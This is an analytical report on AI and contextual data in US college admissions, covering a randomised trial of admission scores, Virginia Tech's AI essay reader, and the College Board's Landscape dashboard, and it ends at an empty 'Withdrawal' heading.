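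Lee and colleagues conclude that their data rule out substantial sensitivity. That seems right in percentage points, but the relative effect could still be large because only about 4 per cent of these applicants got in. Out of 1,000 applicants, the office would admit about 40 if it saw their lower scores. Seeing the higher scores instead would add 4 people on the central estimate, though the data are compatible with anything from 2 fewer to 11 more. In relative terms, the interval runs from a 6 per cent fall in an applicant's chances to a 27 per cent rise. Most applicants would care about a 27 per cent difference that depended on which years of data were used to train a model. Reliably detecting an effect the size of the central estimate, 0.42 percentage points, would take about five admissions rounds of this size.

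The gap between the two scores was also fairly small, averaging about two points among applicants whose scores differed. The trial therefore mostly tests whether officers treat a 7 differently from a 5, and it offers much less evidence about larger gaps, such as between a 9 and a 2.

### Larger gaps between the scores

If officers were following the scores, a larger gap should have a larger effect. Lee and colleagues looked for this pattern, but their estimates switch between positive and negative. However, for applicants whom Model 1 scored higher, their breakdown mistakenly subtracts the admission rate under the higher score from the rate under the lower one, which reverses the sign. The table below uses their published rates and corrects the subtraction.

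| Gap between scores | Applicants | Admitted, higher score shown | Admitted, lower score shown | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,375 | 4.6% | 5.1% | −0.5 |
| 2 | 3,880 | 4.9% | 3.7% | +1.2 |
| 3 | 2,213 | 4.0% | 1.6% | +2.4 |
| 4 | 1,156 | 3.7% | 3.3% | +0.4 |
| 5 | 462 | 0.4% | 4.7% | −4.3 |
| 6 | 164 | 2.4% | 1.2% | +1.2 |

These figures are less reassuring than the original ones. With a gap of three points, applicants were more than twice as likely to get in when officers saw the higher score, and the effect is positive in both groups. At five points the effect is strongly reversed, although the office admitted only about 12 of those 462 people. The effect doesn't grow steadily with the gap, as it should if officers were just following the score, and dividing a sample this finely is likely to produce a few odd results. Still, the result for three-point gaps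 is worth checking in another year's data.

The same slip seems to affect a test on the 3,561 applicants whose scores differed and who had a 9 or 10 from at least one model. The paper reports an average effect of −0.5 percentage points, but its published rates imply about +0.5, with a standard error of about one point. Between 9 and 10 per cent of these applicants were admitted, so a relative increase of about a quarter is possible for them too. The slip doesn't affect the main estimate of 0.42.

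Among applicants from under-represented minorities, the estimated effect is +1.6 points with a standard error of 1.2, which is compatible with both no effect and an increase of four points. Lee and colleagues found no statistically significant effect in any demographic group, but a trial with few admissions in each group would detect only large effects.

### Why the scores may have mattered so little

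Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the scores influenced decisions, but a model that predicts officers' decisions well would produce the same pattern even if no officer looked at the scores.

They suggest two explanations for the small effect. Officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have taken it seriously but discounted small differences. The trial can't distinguish between these. Officers could only discount differences crudely, because each saw one score and didn't know whether the other model disagreed. An officer might, for example, treat everything from 4 to 7 as middling. That would hide the effect of most gaps in this trial, but a jump from 4 to 9 could still matter.

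The score may also have given officers little new information. The models were trained to imitate the office's own judgement of grades, activities and essays, and the officers had the same material, plus the letters of recommendation.

The admissions officers were harder to sway than the online participants in the study by Wilson and colleagues, who followed biased recommendations. Those participants had little time and an explicit suggestion about whom to pick, while the officers had experience, a whole file and a vague signal, which the office had told them not to treat as a verdict. Any of these differences might explain why the officers were less swayed, but the trial didn't vary them.

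Lee and colleagues compare their result with studies of risk scores in US courts, which have mixed findings. A randomised trial found that giving judges a score for defendants awaiting trial had little overall effect on their decisions. In Virginia, however, higher risk scores led judges to pass longer sentences, although judges were lenient towards young defendants with high scores. In Kentucky, judges departed from a recommendation based on risk scores more harshly for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. A score can therefore still have a large influence when an experienced professional makes the final decision, and the professional's corrections can be unfair.

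### Scores, cut-offs and summaries that the trial didn't test

Every officer in the trial saw a score, so comparing the models could not reveal whether seeing any score at all made officers read essays less carefully. Bastedo (2022) avoided this problem by studying officers at eight selective universities who saw a dashboard about applicants' backgrounds for some applications and not for others.

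The result doesn't apply to a cut-off either. Suppose an office reads only files with a score of 8 or more, and an applicant gets 8 from one model and 7 from the other. The choice of model then determines whether anyone reads the file, and no officer can disagree with a 7 on a file they never see. The two models gave different scores to 73.2 per cent of applicants, so this would happen to many people near the cut-off. A ranked list that staff don't have time to finish would have the same problem.

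The trial also did not test written summaries. An officer who has read a file can disregard a score fairly easily. A summary that leaves out a parent's illness is harder to disregard, because the officer may never learn that anything is missing.

Lee and colleagues don't report how long officers spent on each application, and people still reviewed every file, so there's no evidence that the scores saved work. Reviewing every file may also be one reason the scores had so little influence.

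### Taking race out of the ranking

The trial's models used race as an input. In June 2023 the US Supreme Court effectively banned race-conscious college admissions, so universities had to remove that information from their models. In 2024 Lee, Harvey and colleagues, in *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit*, estimated what this would do to a ranking at the same university. (The first author is Jinsook Lee, while Hansol Lee led the trial.)

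The researchers trained a model to predict admission using applications from three years, then ranked the 15,540 applicants in the 2022–23 regular round. The admissions office wanted to read the top fifth of the ranking first. The researchers then removed the 12 inputs describing race and ethnicity, retrained the model and compared the new top fifth with the old one. For comparison, they also tried removing the applicant's intended major and, separately, everything that applicants can't control, such as gender, family income and type of school.

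| Information the model used | Under-represented minorities in the top fifth | Low-income applicants in the top fifth | Applicants in the top fifth whom the office had admitted or put on its waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 53% | 31% | 47% |
| Everything except race | 20% | 26% | 49% |
| Everything except intended major | 52% | 32% | 46% |
| Only what applicants can control | 15% | 16% | 46% |

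Removing race from the model cut the share of under-represented minorities in the top fifth by 62 per cent. They made up 16 per cent of all applicants and 51 per cent of those admitted, so the original model was close to the admissions office's own choices.

The average test score in the top fifth rose only slightly, from the 97.0th percentile to the 97.8th, or roughly from 1480 to 1490 on the SAT. Both measures of merit are imperfect. Only about two-thirds of applicants submitted test scores, and the office could take race into account when it made its admission and waiting-list decisions. The study is better evidence that the two groups had similar test scores than that they would have done equally well at university.

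The researchers also measured how much of the ranking came down to chance. They trained the same model 1,000 times on random resamples of the same past applications and checked whether each applicant landed in the top fifth. For each applicant they calculated self-consistency, which is the probability that two of the models, picked at random, agree:

sc = 1 − 2M₀M₁ / (M(M − 1))

M is the number of models, M₁ is the number that put the applicant in the top fifth, and M₀ is the number that don't. If 975 of the 1,000 models give an applicant the same result, sc is about 0.95. If the models split evenly, sc is about 0.5. The study counts a result as consistent if sc is 0.95 or above.

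By this standard, only 9 per cent of applicants were consistently in the top fifth and 60 per cent were consistently outside it. The other 31 per cent could land on either side depending on the resample. More than half of the places in any one model's top fifth therefore went to people whom a fair number of equally reasonable models would have left out. After race was removed, the share consistently in the top fifth fell to 5 per cent, and the share with arbitrary results rose to 42 per cent. One likely reason is that race had been a strong predictor of past decisions. Without it, more applicants have similar predicted chances, and small changes in the data can reorder them.

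Results became more arbitrary for most groups, including white and Asian applicants. They became slightly less arbitrary for Black applicants, but only because the new models left them out of the top fifth more consistently.

These are changes in a ranking, and their effect on admissions is uncertain. Lee, Harvey and colleagues assume that officers add good candidates to the class as they read, so the class may be full before they reach the later files. The trial partly tests this assumption. If officers read high-scoring files first and the early files had a big advantage, showing the higher score should have raised admission rates noticeably. The small effect is some evidence against the assumption, but removing race could move applicants much further down a ranking than the two points typical of the trial.

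The simulation also changes as little as possible. The model without race is still trained on decisions made when race counted. A university could choose a different target or give more weight to family income, and applicants can change what they write about. At Cornell University, Black, Hispanic and Indigenous students made up 14 per cent of new first-years in 2026, the lowest share since the ruling, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Black, Hispanic, Indigenous Enrollment at Cornell Falls to Lowest Level* (2026). This fits the direction of the forecast but doesn't test the model, because the university in the study is anonymous and enrolment depends on much more than a ranking.

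### Do people and models decide better together?

The trial measured whether decisions changed, but could not measure whether they improved. Researchers have studied that question mostly in experiments where the right answer is known. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, each comparing people working alone, AI working alone and the two together.

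On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people without it. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The loss was slightly larger, at 0.27, for tasks where people chose between fixed options, as admissions officers do. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

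The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one set of experiments, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong places.

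More recent AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second comparison used only 54 experiments, and the researchers checked a small sample of the agents' work. They also excluded simple predictive models, so the 2024 analysis is the closer match for a score from 1 to 10, and the 2026 one for a written summary. Combinations tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the experiments weren't designed to show whether dividing the work was the cause.

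None of this contradicts the admissions trial. If officers ignored the score, the office was getting their unaided judgement. That protects applicants from an arbitrary model, but it also means the score can't have improved the decisions. An office can't easily get the benefit of a useful score without the harm from its errors, because an officer who lets the score change decisions will sometimes change one because the score is wrong.

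Officers could in principle learn when a score is worth following. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that participants were told the right answer after each case in only 10. When the AI explained its output but participants got no such feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, it did better by 0.30, although that estimate is uncertain and no experiment had varied the feedback directly. Admissions officers would find it hard to learn this way because they get late results for admitted students and none for the rest.

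## Virginia Tech's AI essay reader

Virginia Tech, a public university in the United States, uses AI only to score application essays, whereas the models in the admissions trial scored whole applications. In July 2025 it announced that an AI reader would replace one of the two people who had scored each essay, starting with the 2025–26 admissions round.

Applicants write four short answers of up to 120 words each. The university lists these on Common App, the application platform, as part of a holistic review that also covers courses, grades, intended major, personal qualities and optional test scores. Juan Espinoza, the vice provost for enrolment, has said that academic results drive the decision and that essays add more for some majors than for others.

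### One person and one model

A member of the admissions team scores each essay on a 12-point scale, and so does the AI. If their scores differ by more than two points, a second person reads the essay. Staff then make the admission decision. Under the old system, two people scored every essay, and a third read it only if their scores differed by more than four points.

The new rule is stricter in that an essay with scores of 9 and 5, which needed no further reading before, now goes to another person. But an essay on which the person and the AI roughly agree now has one human reader instead of two.

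Virginia Tech's *FAQs* describe a large language model that the university's researchers trained, validated, and tested for accuracy and fairness. Louis Hickman, a psychologist who studies machine learning in the workplace, leads the team. Espinoza described the final version as three language models that vote on the score after software removes the applicant's identifying details. The announcement and the FAQs don't name the models, give accuracy figures, or explain how two scores become one.

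Voting helps when one model makes a mistake that the others don't, but models often make the same mistakes. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) compared 18 language models with human raters on 1,000 school essays, scored from 1 to 6. Depending on the model, 5 to 18 per cent of scores were at least two points away from the human score. On 36 essays, at least two-thirds of the models were that far off, and people had given most of these essays a 5 or 6. A vote among three models would probably have got many of these essays wrong too.

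The models in that comparison had no training examples for the task, so Virginia Tech's system may do better. The short answers it reads may also be easier for a model to score as people would. The 18 models agreed most closely with people where human scores depended least on an essay's length, and a 120-word limit leaves little room for length to affect the score.

### Checking the 8,000 hours

Gecker (2025), in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout*, quotes Espinoza as saying that the AI saves at least 8,000 hours, based on two minutes per essay and the previous year's applications. There were 57,622 of those, so one human reading of every essay takes

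57,622 × 4 × 2 minutes = 460,976 minutes, or about 7,700 hours.

The claim is therefore slightly high but roughly right, as long as a second person is never needed. Let d be the share of essays that go to a second person now, and t the share that went to a third person before. The saving is then

7,700 × (1 + t − d) hours.

The table ignores the old third readings and rounds to the nearest hundred.

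| Essays that need a second person | Hours of human reading | Hours saved compared with two readers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7,700 | 7,700 |
| 10% | 8,500 | 6,900 |
| 20% | 9,200 | 6,100 |
| 50% | 11,500 | 3,800 |

The stricter threshold could substantially reduce the saving. Suppose the difference between any two readers' scores, whether the readers are human or AI, follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of two points. After rounding to whole points, the scores would differ by more than four points on about 2 per cent of essays and by more than two points on about 21 per cent. The saving would then be about 6,200 hours.

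Gecker reports that the university had about 200 essay readers and was notifying applicants later and later. Shared equally, 6,200 hours is still a lot of reading, at about 31 hours per reader. Espinoza has said that the second readers were faculty and staff volunteers, so the university mostly saves their time rather than money on salaries.

Virginia Tech could have saved as much time without AI by asking for two essays per applicant and having two people read each one. That would take 7,700 hours, the same as four essays with one human reader each. The university would learn less about each applicant, but two people would still read every essay. Georgia Tech and the University of Georgia have both dropped their additional application essays, according to 95.5 WSB's *Georgia Tech joins UGA in dropping additional application essays* (2026). Georgia Tech said it wanted to simplify the process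 for students.

### How confirming a score can change it

Espinoza stresses that the AI only confirms human scores and makes no admission decisions. But it influences which human scores get a second look.

If a reader gives an unusual essay a 10 and the AI gives it a 6, a second person reads it, and the score may come down. If the reader had missed the point and also given it a 6, the scores would have matched and nobody else would have read it. Under the old system, a second person might have seen what the first one missed. The new check works well against a careless or biased reader whose score is far from the AI's, but it works badly when the reader and the AI miss the same thing.

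The AI's scores may also bunch in the middle. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, models gave an average of 4.0 to essays that people scored 6 and 2.15 to essays that people scored 1. In the extreme case, a model that gave every essay a 7 out of 12 would count as agreeing with any human score from 5 to 9, even though it couldn't tell one essay from another. A low disagreement rate would therefore not be enough to show that the AI reader works. The university would also need to report how often the AI identifies the essays that people consider excellent or poor.

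Whether readers see the AI's score before giving their own also matters. Experienced officers in the randomised trial seemed to resist a vague score, but they had the whole file. A reader with 120 words and two minutes has much less basis for questioning the AI's score.

The university tells worried applicants that a person reads every essay and that only admissions staff make final decisions. This is a real difference from a cut-off, which leaves some applications unread. But with 200 people scoring essays, the officer who decides on an applicant may well not have read that applicant's essays. An officer who has only the scores knows only what they convey about the essays.

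### What a number out of 12 leaves out

A rubric score records how well an essay meets criteria that the university chose in advance. Suppose one applicant writes about interpreting for a grandparent in hospital every evening, another writes about organising a food drive, and both get a 9. The score reflects that both showed commitment to other people, but it leaves out the evenings in hospital, which might explain a weak term in chemistry. Espinoza has said that essay readers see only the questions and answers, so they can't connect the hospital visits to the transcript, and the officer who reads the transcript may have only the score.

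Gecker reports that Stony Brook University in New York is testing a tool that condenses essays and recommendation letters to highlight circumstances such as an illness, a parent's death or caring for siblings, so that staff can read the transcript with these in mind. Virginia Tech has little to condense, because applicants' four answers total at most 480 words. By the university's estimate, an officer could read them in eight minutes, which seems reasonable at least for borderline applicants.

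A score can still preserve useful information about applicants. Hickman co-wrote the 2023 paper *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions*, for which admissions officers and research assistants marked 3,131 essays about activities and jobs for the presence or absence of seven personal qualities, including intrinsic motivation and willingness to help others. Language models trained on these marks reproduced the human judgements across demographic groups. For 309,594 applicants nationwide, the models' scores together improved predictions of who would graduate within six years.

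That is better evidence than most admissions software has, because it includes what happened to students later. But the study kept seven qualities separate, while Virginia Tech gives each essay one number. Graduation is also only part of what a university hopes for. And the applicants wrote their essays before chatbots were widely available, because researchers had to wait six years to see whether they graduated.

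The fairness result may not carry over to a different model either. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, Huang and Wilson (2025) tested three general-purpose language models and an older scoring program on 541 essays by eight- to ten-year-olds. Both kinds of system differed from human raters on essays by children still learning English, though the gaps were larger for the older program and subtler for the language models. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) found that agreement was specific to the model, the prompt and the institution, so other universities that want to copy Virginia Tech would have to run their own tests.

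### The first year

In October 2026 Virginia Tech reported a record 58,052 applications and an entering class of 7,495 for the first round with the AI reader. It doesn't seem to have published any fairness results from that round, or the share of essays that needed a second person. Without that share, nobody outside the university can tell which row of the table above is closest to the truth.

Decision dates would be easier to check. In the last round before the change, Virginia Tech (2025) promised decisions to early applicants by late February and to regular applicants by mid-March. Espinoza hoped to move early decisions up to late January. On 21 January 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) reported that thousands of students would hear sooner that year, but it is unclear whether Virginia Tech met its target.

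Meeting the goal of gaining four weeks wouldn't have proved much about the AI, because the university had also moved its early deadline from 15 November to 1 November, which accounts for about two of those weeks. Virginia Tech's *Dates & Deadlines for 2026-2027* lists 15 November again, so the current round can be compared more cleanly with the years before the AI reader.

### Essays written with AI

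Applicants use language models too. In *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays*, Hagemann (2026) ran 6,000 essays from one US medical school through GPTZero, a commercial program that estimates the likelihood that a person wrote a text without AI. Half the essays came from 2021–22, before ChatGPT, and half from 2023–24. The program rated 12.3 per cent of the later main personal statements as more likely than not to involve AI, compared with 2.7 per cent of the earlier ones.

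Since hardly anyone could have used a chatbot in 2021–22, the 2.7 per cent are probably false alarms. If the false-alarm rate stayed the same and the program catches a share s of the essays that involve AI, the true share is

(0.123 − 0.027) / (s − 0.027).

This gives about 10 per cent if the program catches them all, and about 20 per cent if it catches half. The lower figure is probably too low, because the program performed almost perfectly on unedited chatbot essays but applicants can edit theirs. All of these applicants had also certified that their essays were not the product of AI. The figures come from the first full admissions round after ChatGPT's release, and use has very likely grown since.

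The signs of AI were stronger in answers to the school's own supplementary questions, such as one about a failure, than in the general personal statement. Virginia Tech's four short-answer questions resemble those supplementary questions. Hagemann advises against using AI detection on individual applicants. The detection program also rated essays from applicants who needed a visa as more likely to involve AI. This might be because those applicants used AI more, or because the program tends to mistake non-native speakers' English for AI writing.

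In the medical school study, signs of AI didn't predict who got an interview or a place, but the school accepted only 93 of the 1,189 applicants sampled from 2023–24, so the study could have missed a modest effect. *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (2026), by contrast, found a disadvantage for poorer applicants in college admissions. Estimated AI use rose sharply in 2024, especially among poorer applicants, and increased use was associated with a larger fall in their predicted chance of admission than in that of richer applicants, even after controlling for academic record and writing style. Poorer applicants may have been using chatbots in place of help they couldn't afford, and getting less from it.

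Chatbot help probably makes an essay's rubric score less reliable, more than it does the facts in the essay. A chatbot can supply the signs of motivation and kindness that earn points on a rubric. But if an applicant's story about evenings in hospital is true, the university still learns about them from a paragraph that a chatbot has polished. Caltech has started checking applicants' claims about their research directly. According to Gecker, applicants who submit research projects answer an AI chatbot's questions about their work on video, and faculty members review the recordings.

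An earlier AI system at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill evaluated the grammar and style of applicants' essays, which are what a chatbot can most easily fix. The student newspaper, The Daily Tar Heel, reported its use in January 2025. After many complaints, the university updated its website to explain that AI programs provide "data points" about essays and transcripts, and that trained people evaluate every application comprehensively. Virginia Tech gave much the same reply, but it announced its system before using it.

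### Congress asks for the facts

On 7 September 2026 the House Committee on Education and Workforce asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's investigative agency, to look into AI in admissions and scholarships. In a letter signed by its chairman, Tim Walberg, the committee asked how colleges use AI and how widely, how they check that its outputs are accurate and impartial, and how they identify and address applicants' own use of AI.

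The letter says AI may help colleges cope with growing numbers of applications. It also mentions reports that some colleges use AI to make final admission decisions, or are considering it, but doesn't name any. Walberg told Mitchell that the answers should help determine whether Congress needs to act (*House Ed Committee Investigates How AI Affects College Admissions*, 2026). The GAO doesn't appear to have published a reply yet.

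The Virginia General Assembly has ordered a separate review of AI in the state's colleges. Axios' *Virginia colleges race to build AI-ready campuses* (2026) describes the review as covering academic integrity and classroom use, so it may not cover admissions. The reviewers have until 30 November 2027 to finish their meetings. If Virginia Tech keeps using its AI reader, it will have completed two admissions rounds with it by then.

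## The College Board's context dashboard

An admissions officer reading a transcript may know little about the applicant's school. An applicant who took three advanced courses may have taken every one the school offered, or may have avoided a dozen others. The College Board, the non-profit organisation that runs the SAT, built a dashboard that showed figures about an applicant's school and neighbourhood next to the application, and officers still made the judgement themselves.

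*Educational Context Matters*, a College Board paper (Howell, Hurwitz and colleagues, 2022), reports that colleges had no basic school profile for about a quarter of their applicants. Most admissions readers reviewed more than 100 applications a week in the busy season, so they had little time to look things up. The dashboard could save them that search, but they still had to read the whole file. *Admitting Students in Context* (Bastedo, Bell and colleagues, 2022) leaves the question of whether the dashboard made their work simpler to later research.

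### From one score to two

The pilot began in 2017 with 10 colleges and had grown to 50 by 2019, according to a summary by Georgetown University. The first version, called the Environmental Context Dashboard, was a spreadsheet. Near the top it showed an "Overall Adversity Index" from 1 to 100, coloured from green to red, with higher numbers meaning more disadvantage. The index was the average of two numbers, one for the applicant's school and one for the neighbourhood.

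In May 2019 the Wall Street Journal called the dashboard's index an "adversity score". EdSurge's *College Board to Add Adversity Score to SAT* (2019) describes the College Board's own example, a student with a disadvantage level of 86, and reports that people asked how anyone could put an accurate number on adversity. Some of the anger was based on a misunderstanding, because the dashboard never changed anyone's SAT score. The College Board dropped the index anyway in August. Newser's *College Board Decides New SAT Score Was Wrong* quotes the organisation's chief executive, David Coleman, as saying that "the idea of a single score was wrong". He thought the single score had confused people and made them believe that the figures described an individual student.

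The replacement, Landscape, showed these measures. Advanced Placement (AP) courses are university-level courses that pupils take at school.

| What the officer saw | How the College Board calculated it |
|---|---|
| School location and size | City, suburb, town or rural area, and the average size of the last three final-year classes |
| Poorer pupils | Three-year average share eligible for free or cheaper lunches, for public schools only |
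| Colleges that pupils go to | Average of the median SAT scores at the four-year colleges that recent pupils attended |
| AP courses | Share of final-year pupils taking an AP exam, exams per taker, average score and number of different exams |
| Test score in context | The applicant's SAT or converted ACT score beside the school's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles |
| College attendance | Predicted probability that a student enrols at a four-year college |
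| Household structure | Numbers of couples, single-parent families and children in poverty |
| Family income | Median income |
| Housing stability | Vacant homes, renting compared with owning, and how often people move |
| Education level | Typical education of adults |
| Crime | Predicted probability of being a victim of crime |

Officers saw two versions of each of the last six measures. The neighbourhood version covered the applicant's census tract, which usually has a few thousand residents. The school version covered the tracts where the school's college-bound pupils lived, so it mostly described their neighbourhoods rather than the school's teaching.

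Landscape also averaged the six measures into one neighbourhood number and one school number, each from 1 to 100. The College Board had therefore replaced one score with two, and an officer could average them to get something very close to the old index. The National Association of Scholars' *The College Board is Abandoning 'Adversity Scores'* quotes an article by David Randall, who similarly objected that colleges still had all the data they needed to build their own adversity scores.

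Landscape's separate neighbourhood and school scores preserved some information that the old index lost. Suppose one applicant has 80 for neighbourhood and 20 for school, and another has 50 for both. The old index gives both applicants 50, although the first lives in a poor area and attends a school with mostly well-off pupils. Landscape showed that difference, but its six-part averages could still hide similar ones, such as between a place with low incomes and little crime and a place with high incomes and a lot of crime.

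The College Board removed the single overall index, the part of the dashboard that readers valued most. When Bastedo and colleagues surveyed staff at twelve universities, 43 per cent ranked the index as the most useful part, compared with 21 per cent for test scores in context.

Coleman's worry about individuals applies to two scores as much as to one, because everyone in a tract gets the same neighbourhood number. Howell and colleagues matched neighbourhoods to tax records and found that about 10 per cent of SAT takers in the least challenged tenth of neighbourhoods had parents earning less than $65,300, while about 15 per cent of those in the most challenged tenth had parents earning more than that. The neighbourhood number is a good guide to family income on average, but it is wrong about a fair number of people, and an applicant's essay may be the only place where the error shows.

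### Invented applicants

The dashboard grew out of an experiment by Michael Bastedo, Nicholas Bowman and two colleagues at the universities of Michigan and Iowa. In the experiment, reported in *Increasing Admission of Low-Income Students in Engineering* (2016), 311 admissions officers judged three invented applicants by the standards of the officers' own colleges. All three applicants were white men applying for engineering. Two came from upper-middle-class schools. The third, from a poorer school, had good grades in the hardest courses available there but lower test scores than the strongest applicant.

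Every officer saw the parents' education and the school's graduation rate, so they could all tell that the third applicant was poor. A random half also saw details such as the number of AP courses, average test scores, the share of pupils on free or reduced-price lunches, and how the applicant compared with his schoolmates. These officers were 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to recommend him. They also gave higher ratings to academic records and personal essays. Both groups read the same essays, so facts about a school can change how an officer judges an applicant's essay.

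In *Contextualizing the SAT*, Bastedo, Glasener and colleagues (2019) narrowed the context to median SAT scores. They gave 321 officers four invented applicants, all white women interested in the social sciences, and showed about half the officers the medians for each applicant's school and postcode area. In the version for the most selective colleges, a poorer applicant scored 670 in critical reading at a school with a median of 430, and a richer one scored 720 at a school with a median of 600.

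The researchers expected only the poorer applicants to benefit, but officers who saw the medians were more likely to accept both kinds. This makes sense, because both kinds had done better than their schoolmates, and officers could accept as many people as they liked, unlike in a real round. The experiment also varied the essays, with two about overcoming hardship, such as growing up with an alcoholic parent, and two about ordinary interests. The hardship essays made no detectable difference to acceptance. Median scores apparently influenced officers more than personal stories did, though four essays are a small sample of what applicants write.

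### Real files, read again

Invented files contain less than real ones, which also include recommendation letters and often a profile of the school. For the 2022 study, staff at eight selective universities reread 18,286 real applications from earlier rounds, mostly from borderline applicants. Three of the seven authors worked at the College Board. The researchers attached the original dashboard, with its single index, to randomly selected files. Readers first got a short introduction that stressed the importance of an applicant's background and advised them to look at the dashboard before the file.

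Bastedo and colleagues measured how strongly disadvantage was related to the odds of admission (the probability of admission divided by the probability of rejection), adjusting for test scores, gender and ethnicity. The last column below compounds their published figures over 50 points of the index.

| Reading | Odds multiplied by, per point of disadvantage | Odds multiplied by, per 50 points |
|---|---|---|
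| Original decision | 1.006 | 1.35 |
| Reread without the dashboard | 1.011 | 1.73 |
| Reread with the dashboard | 1.009 | 1.57 |

Disadvantage helped applicants more in the rereading than in the original round, and it helped about as much without the dashboard as with it. The small gap between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. Bastedo and colleagues think the introduction primed readers to notice signs of disadvantage already in the essays, letters and school profiles. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't randomise the introduction. Readers may instead have been more generous because nobody had to find financial aid for the applicants they recommended.

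The dashboard did seem to matter in two narrower settings. It led readers to give applicants from schools that sent few applications more credit for outscoring their schoolmates: an extra 100 SAT points relative to the school was associated with an increase of about 2 percentage points in the chance of admission. At the four universities with the most holistic practices, it helped applicants from disadvantaged areas, but this result was significant only at the 10 per cent level, a loose standard. The researchers ran eight such tests, and chance alone would produce about one result at that level. The finding about unfamiliar schools is more convincing, because readers have most to learn about those schools.

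Readers also disagree about what holistic review means. Nearly all of the 311 officers in the first experiment said they practised it. Bastedo and three co-authors sorted the officers' definitions and found that half meant reading the whole file and 19 per cent meant considering the whole person. Only 29 per cent mentioned judging achievements against the opportunities an applicant had had. Eight colleagues at one large public university split evenly between reading the whole file and judging achievements in context. A dashboard about opportunities is unlikely to have much effect on a reader who doesn't think opportunities should count.

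### Landscape in live admissions rounds

In *Can Standardizing Applicant High School and Neighborhood Information Help to Diversify Selective Colleges?*, Mabel, Hurwitz and colleagues (2022) studied real admissions decisions at 43 colleges. They compared the three admissions rounds before each college got the tool with the first round in which the college used it. The data covered more than 3.7 million applicants from 2014–15 to 2019–20.

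*Can better information on applicants’ backgrounds increase socioeconomic diversity at selective colleges?*, the researchers' own summary for Brookings, reports that the chance of admission rose by 5 percentage points for applicants from the most challenging backgrounds. That was 25 per cent higher than the chance for similar applicants the year before, which implies a rise from about 20 to 25 per cent. These applicants were a small part of the pool, so the admitted class changed less. The colleges admitted 8.7 per cent more people from the most challenged third of backgrounds and 2.4 per cent fewer from the least challenged third.

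This effect is much larger than the one in the randomised trial of admissions scores, perhaps because Landscape gave officers facts from outside the file. But the designs also differ. Colleges volunteered for Landscape, and a college that signs up for a tool about disadvantage may already have decided to admit more disadvantaged students. Readers in the field experiment shifted by about as much without the dashboard, which adds to this doubt. The researchers were all current or former College Board employees, although they had no financial stake in the tool and the College Board had no editorial control.

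Enrolment didn't rise overall. Suppose a college used to admit 200 of 1,000 highly disadvantaged applicants, and 80 of them came. If it now admits 250 and 80 still come, the share who accept falls from 40 to 32 per cent, and the campus is no more diverse than before. At nine of the 43 colleges, though, the most disadvantaged applicants became 4 to 10 percentage points more likely to enrol. Most of those nine had also used Landscape in awarding scholarships. Because the nine were picked out afterwards for having the best results, some will have been lucky, but money is a plausible explanation, since an admission offer is little use to someone who can't afford to accept it.

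### What to measure

Landscape probably changed who was admitted even though it never recommended anyone, at least when combined with training and a college's own commitment. Choosing which measures to show therefore matters in much the same way as choosing the weights in a formula.

Howell and colleagues begin their paper with the difficulties of rural pupils, including long distances to the nearest college. None of the six indicators measures distance, but one measures crime and another includes renting. In the most challenged tenth of neighbourhoods, 65 per cent of final-year pupils attended urban schools and 9 per cent attended rural or small-town ones. Rural pupils were most common in the middle of the scale. An index that included distance to a college would presumably place some of them higher on the scale, but the data cannot settle whether it should.

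Other organisations have chosen different measures for their own purposes. The Child Opportunity Index, from researchers at Brandeis and Ohio State universities, includes health and access to good nurseries. The Opportunity Atlas, from university researchers and the US Census Bureau, reports what happened to children who grew up in each tract. A college that used either one instead of Landscape would see some applicants as more disadvantaged and others as less so.

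### Neighbourhood and race

In 2019 some critics objected that the dashboard left race out. Others suspected that colleges would use it to get around state bans on affirmative action, as the Education Writers Association's *College Board Explains ‘Environmental Context Dashboard’* recounts. The College Board replied, then and later, that it had built the tool without any data on race or ethnicity.

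That is true of the inputs, but the output still follows race closely. Howell and colleagues give these figures for final-year pupils in 2020:

| Neighbourhoods | White | Hispanic | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least challenged tenth | about 67% | 10% | 4% |
| Most challenged tenth | 8.5% | 47% | 30% |

An officer who favours applicants from the most challenged tenth will therefore mostly help Black and Hispanic applicants. But a white applicant from the same street gets the same neighbourhood number, which does nothing for a Black applicant from a rich suburb. Mabel and colleagues concluded that neither race nor class is an accurate proxy for the other, and that tools based on class may do little for racial diversity. Landscape would have been a poor substitute for the race data that universities had to remove from their models after 2023.

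The remaining dispute is about motive. Colleges had asked for a tool they could use in every state, including those that ban the consideration of race. A college would ask for this whether it wanted to obey such a ban or get round it.

### Withdrawal

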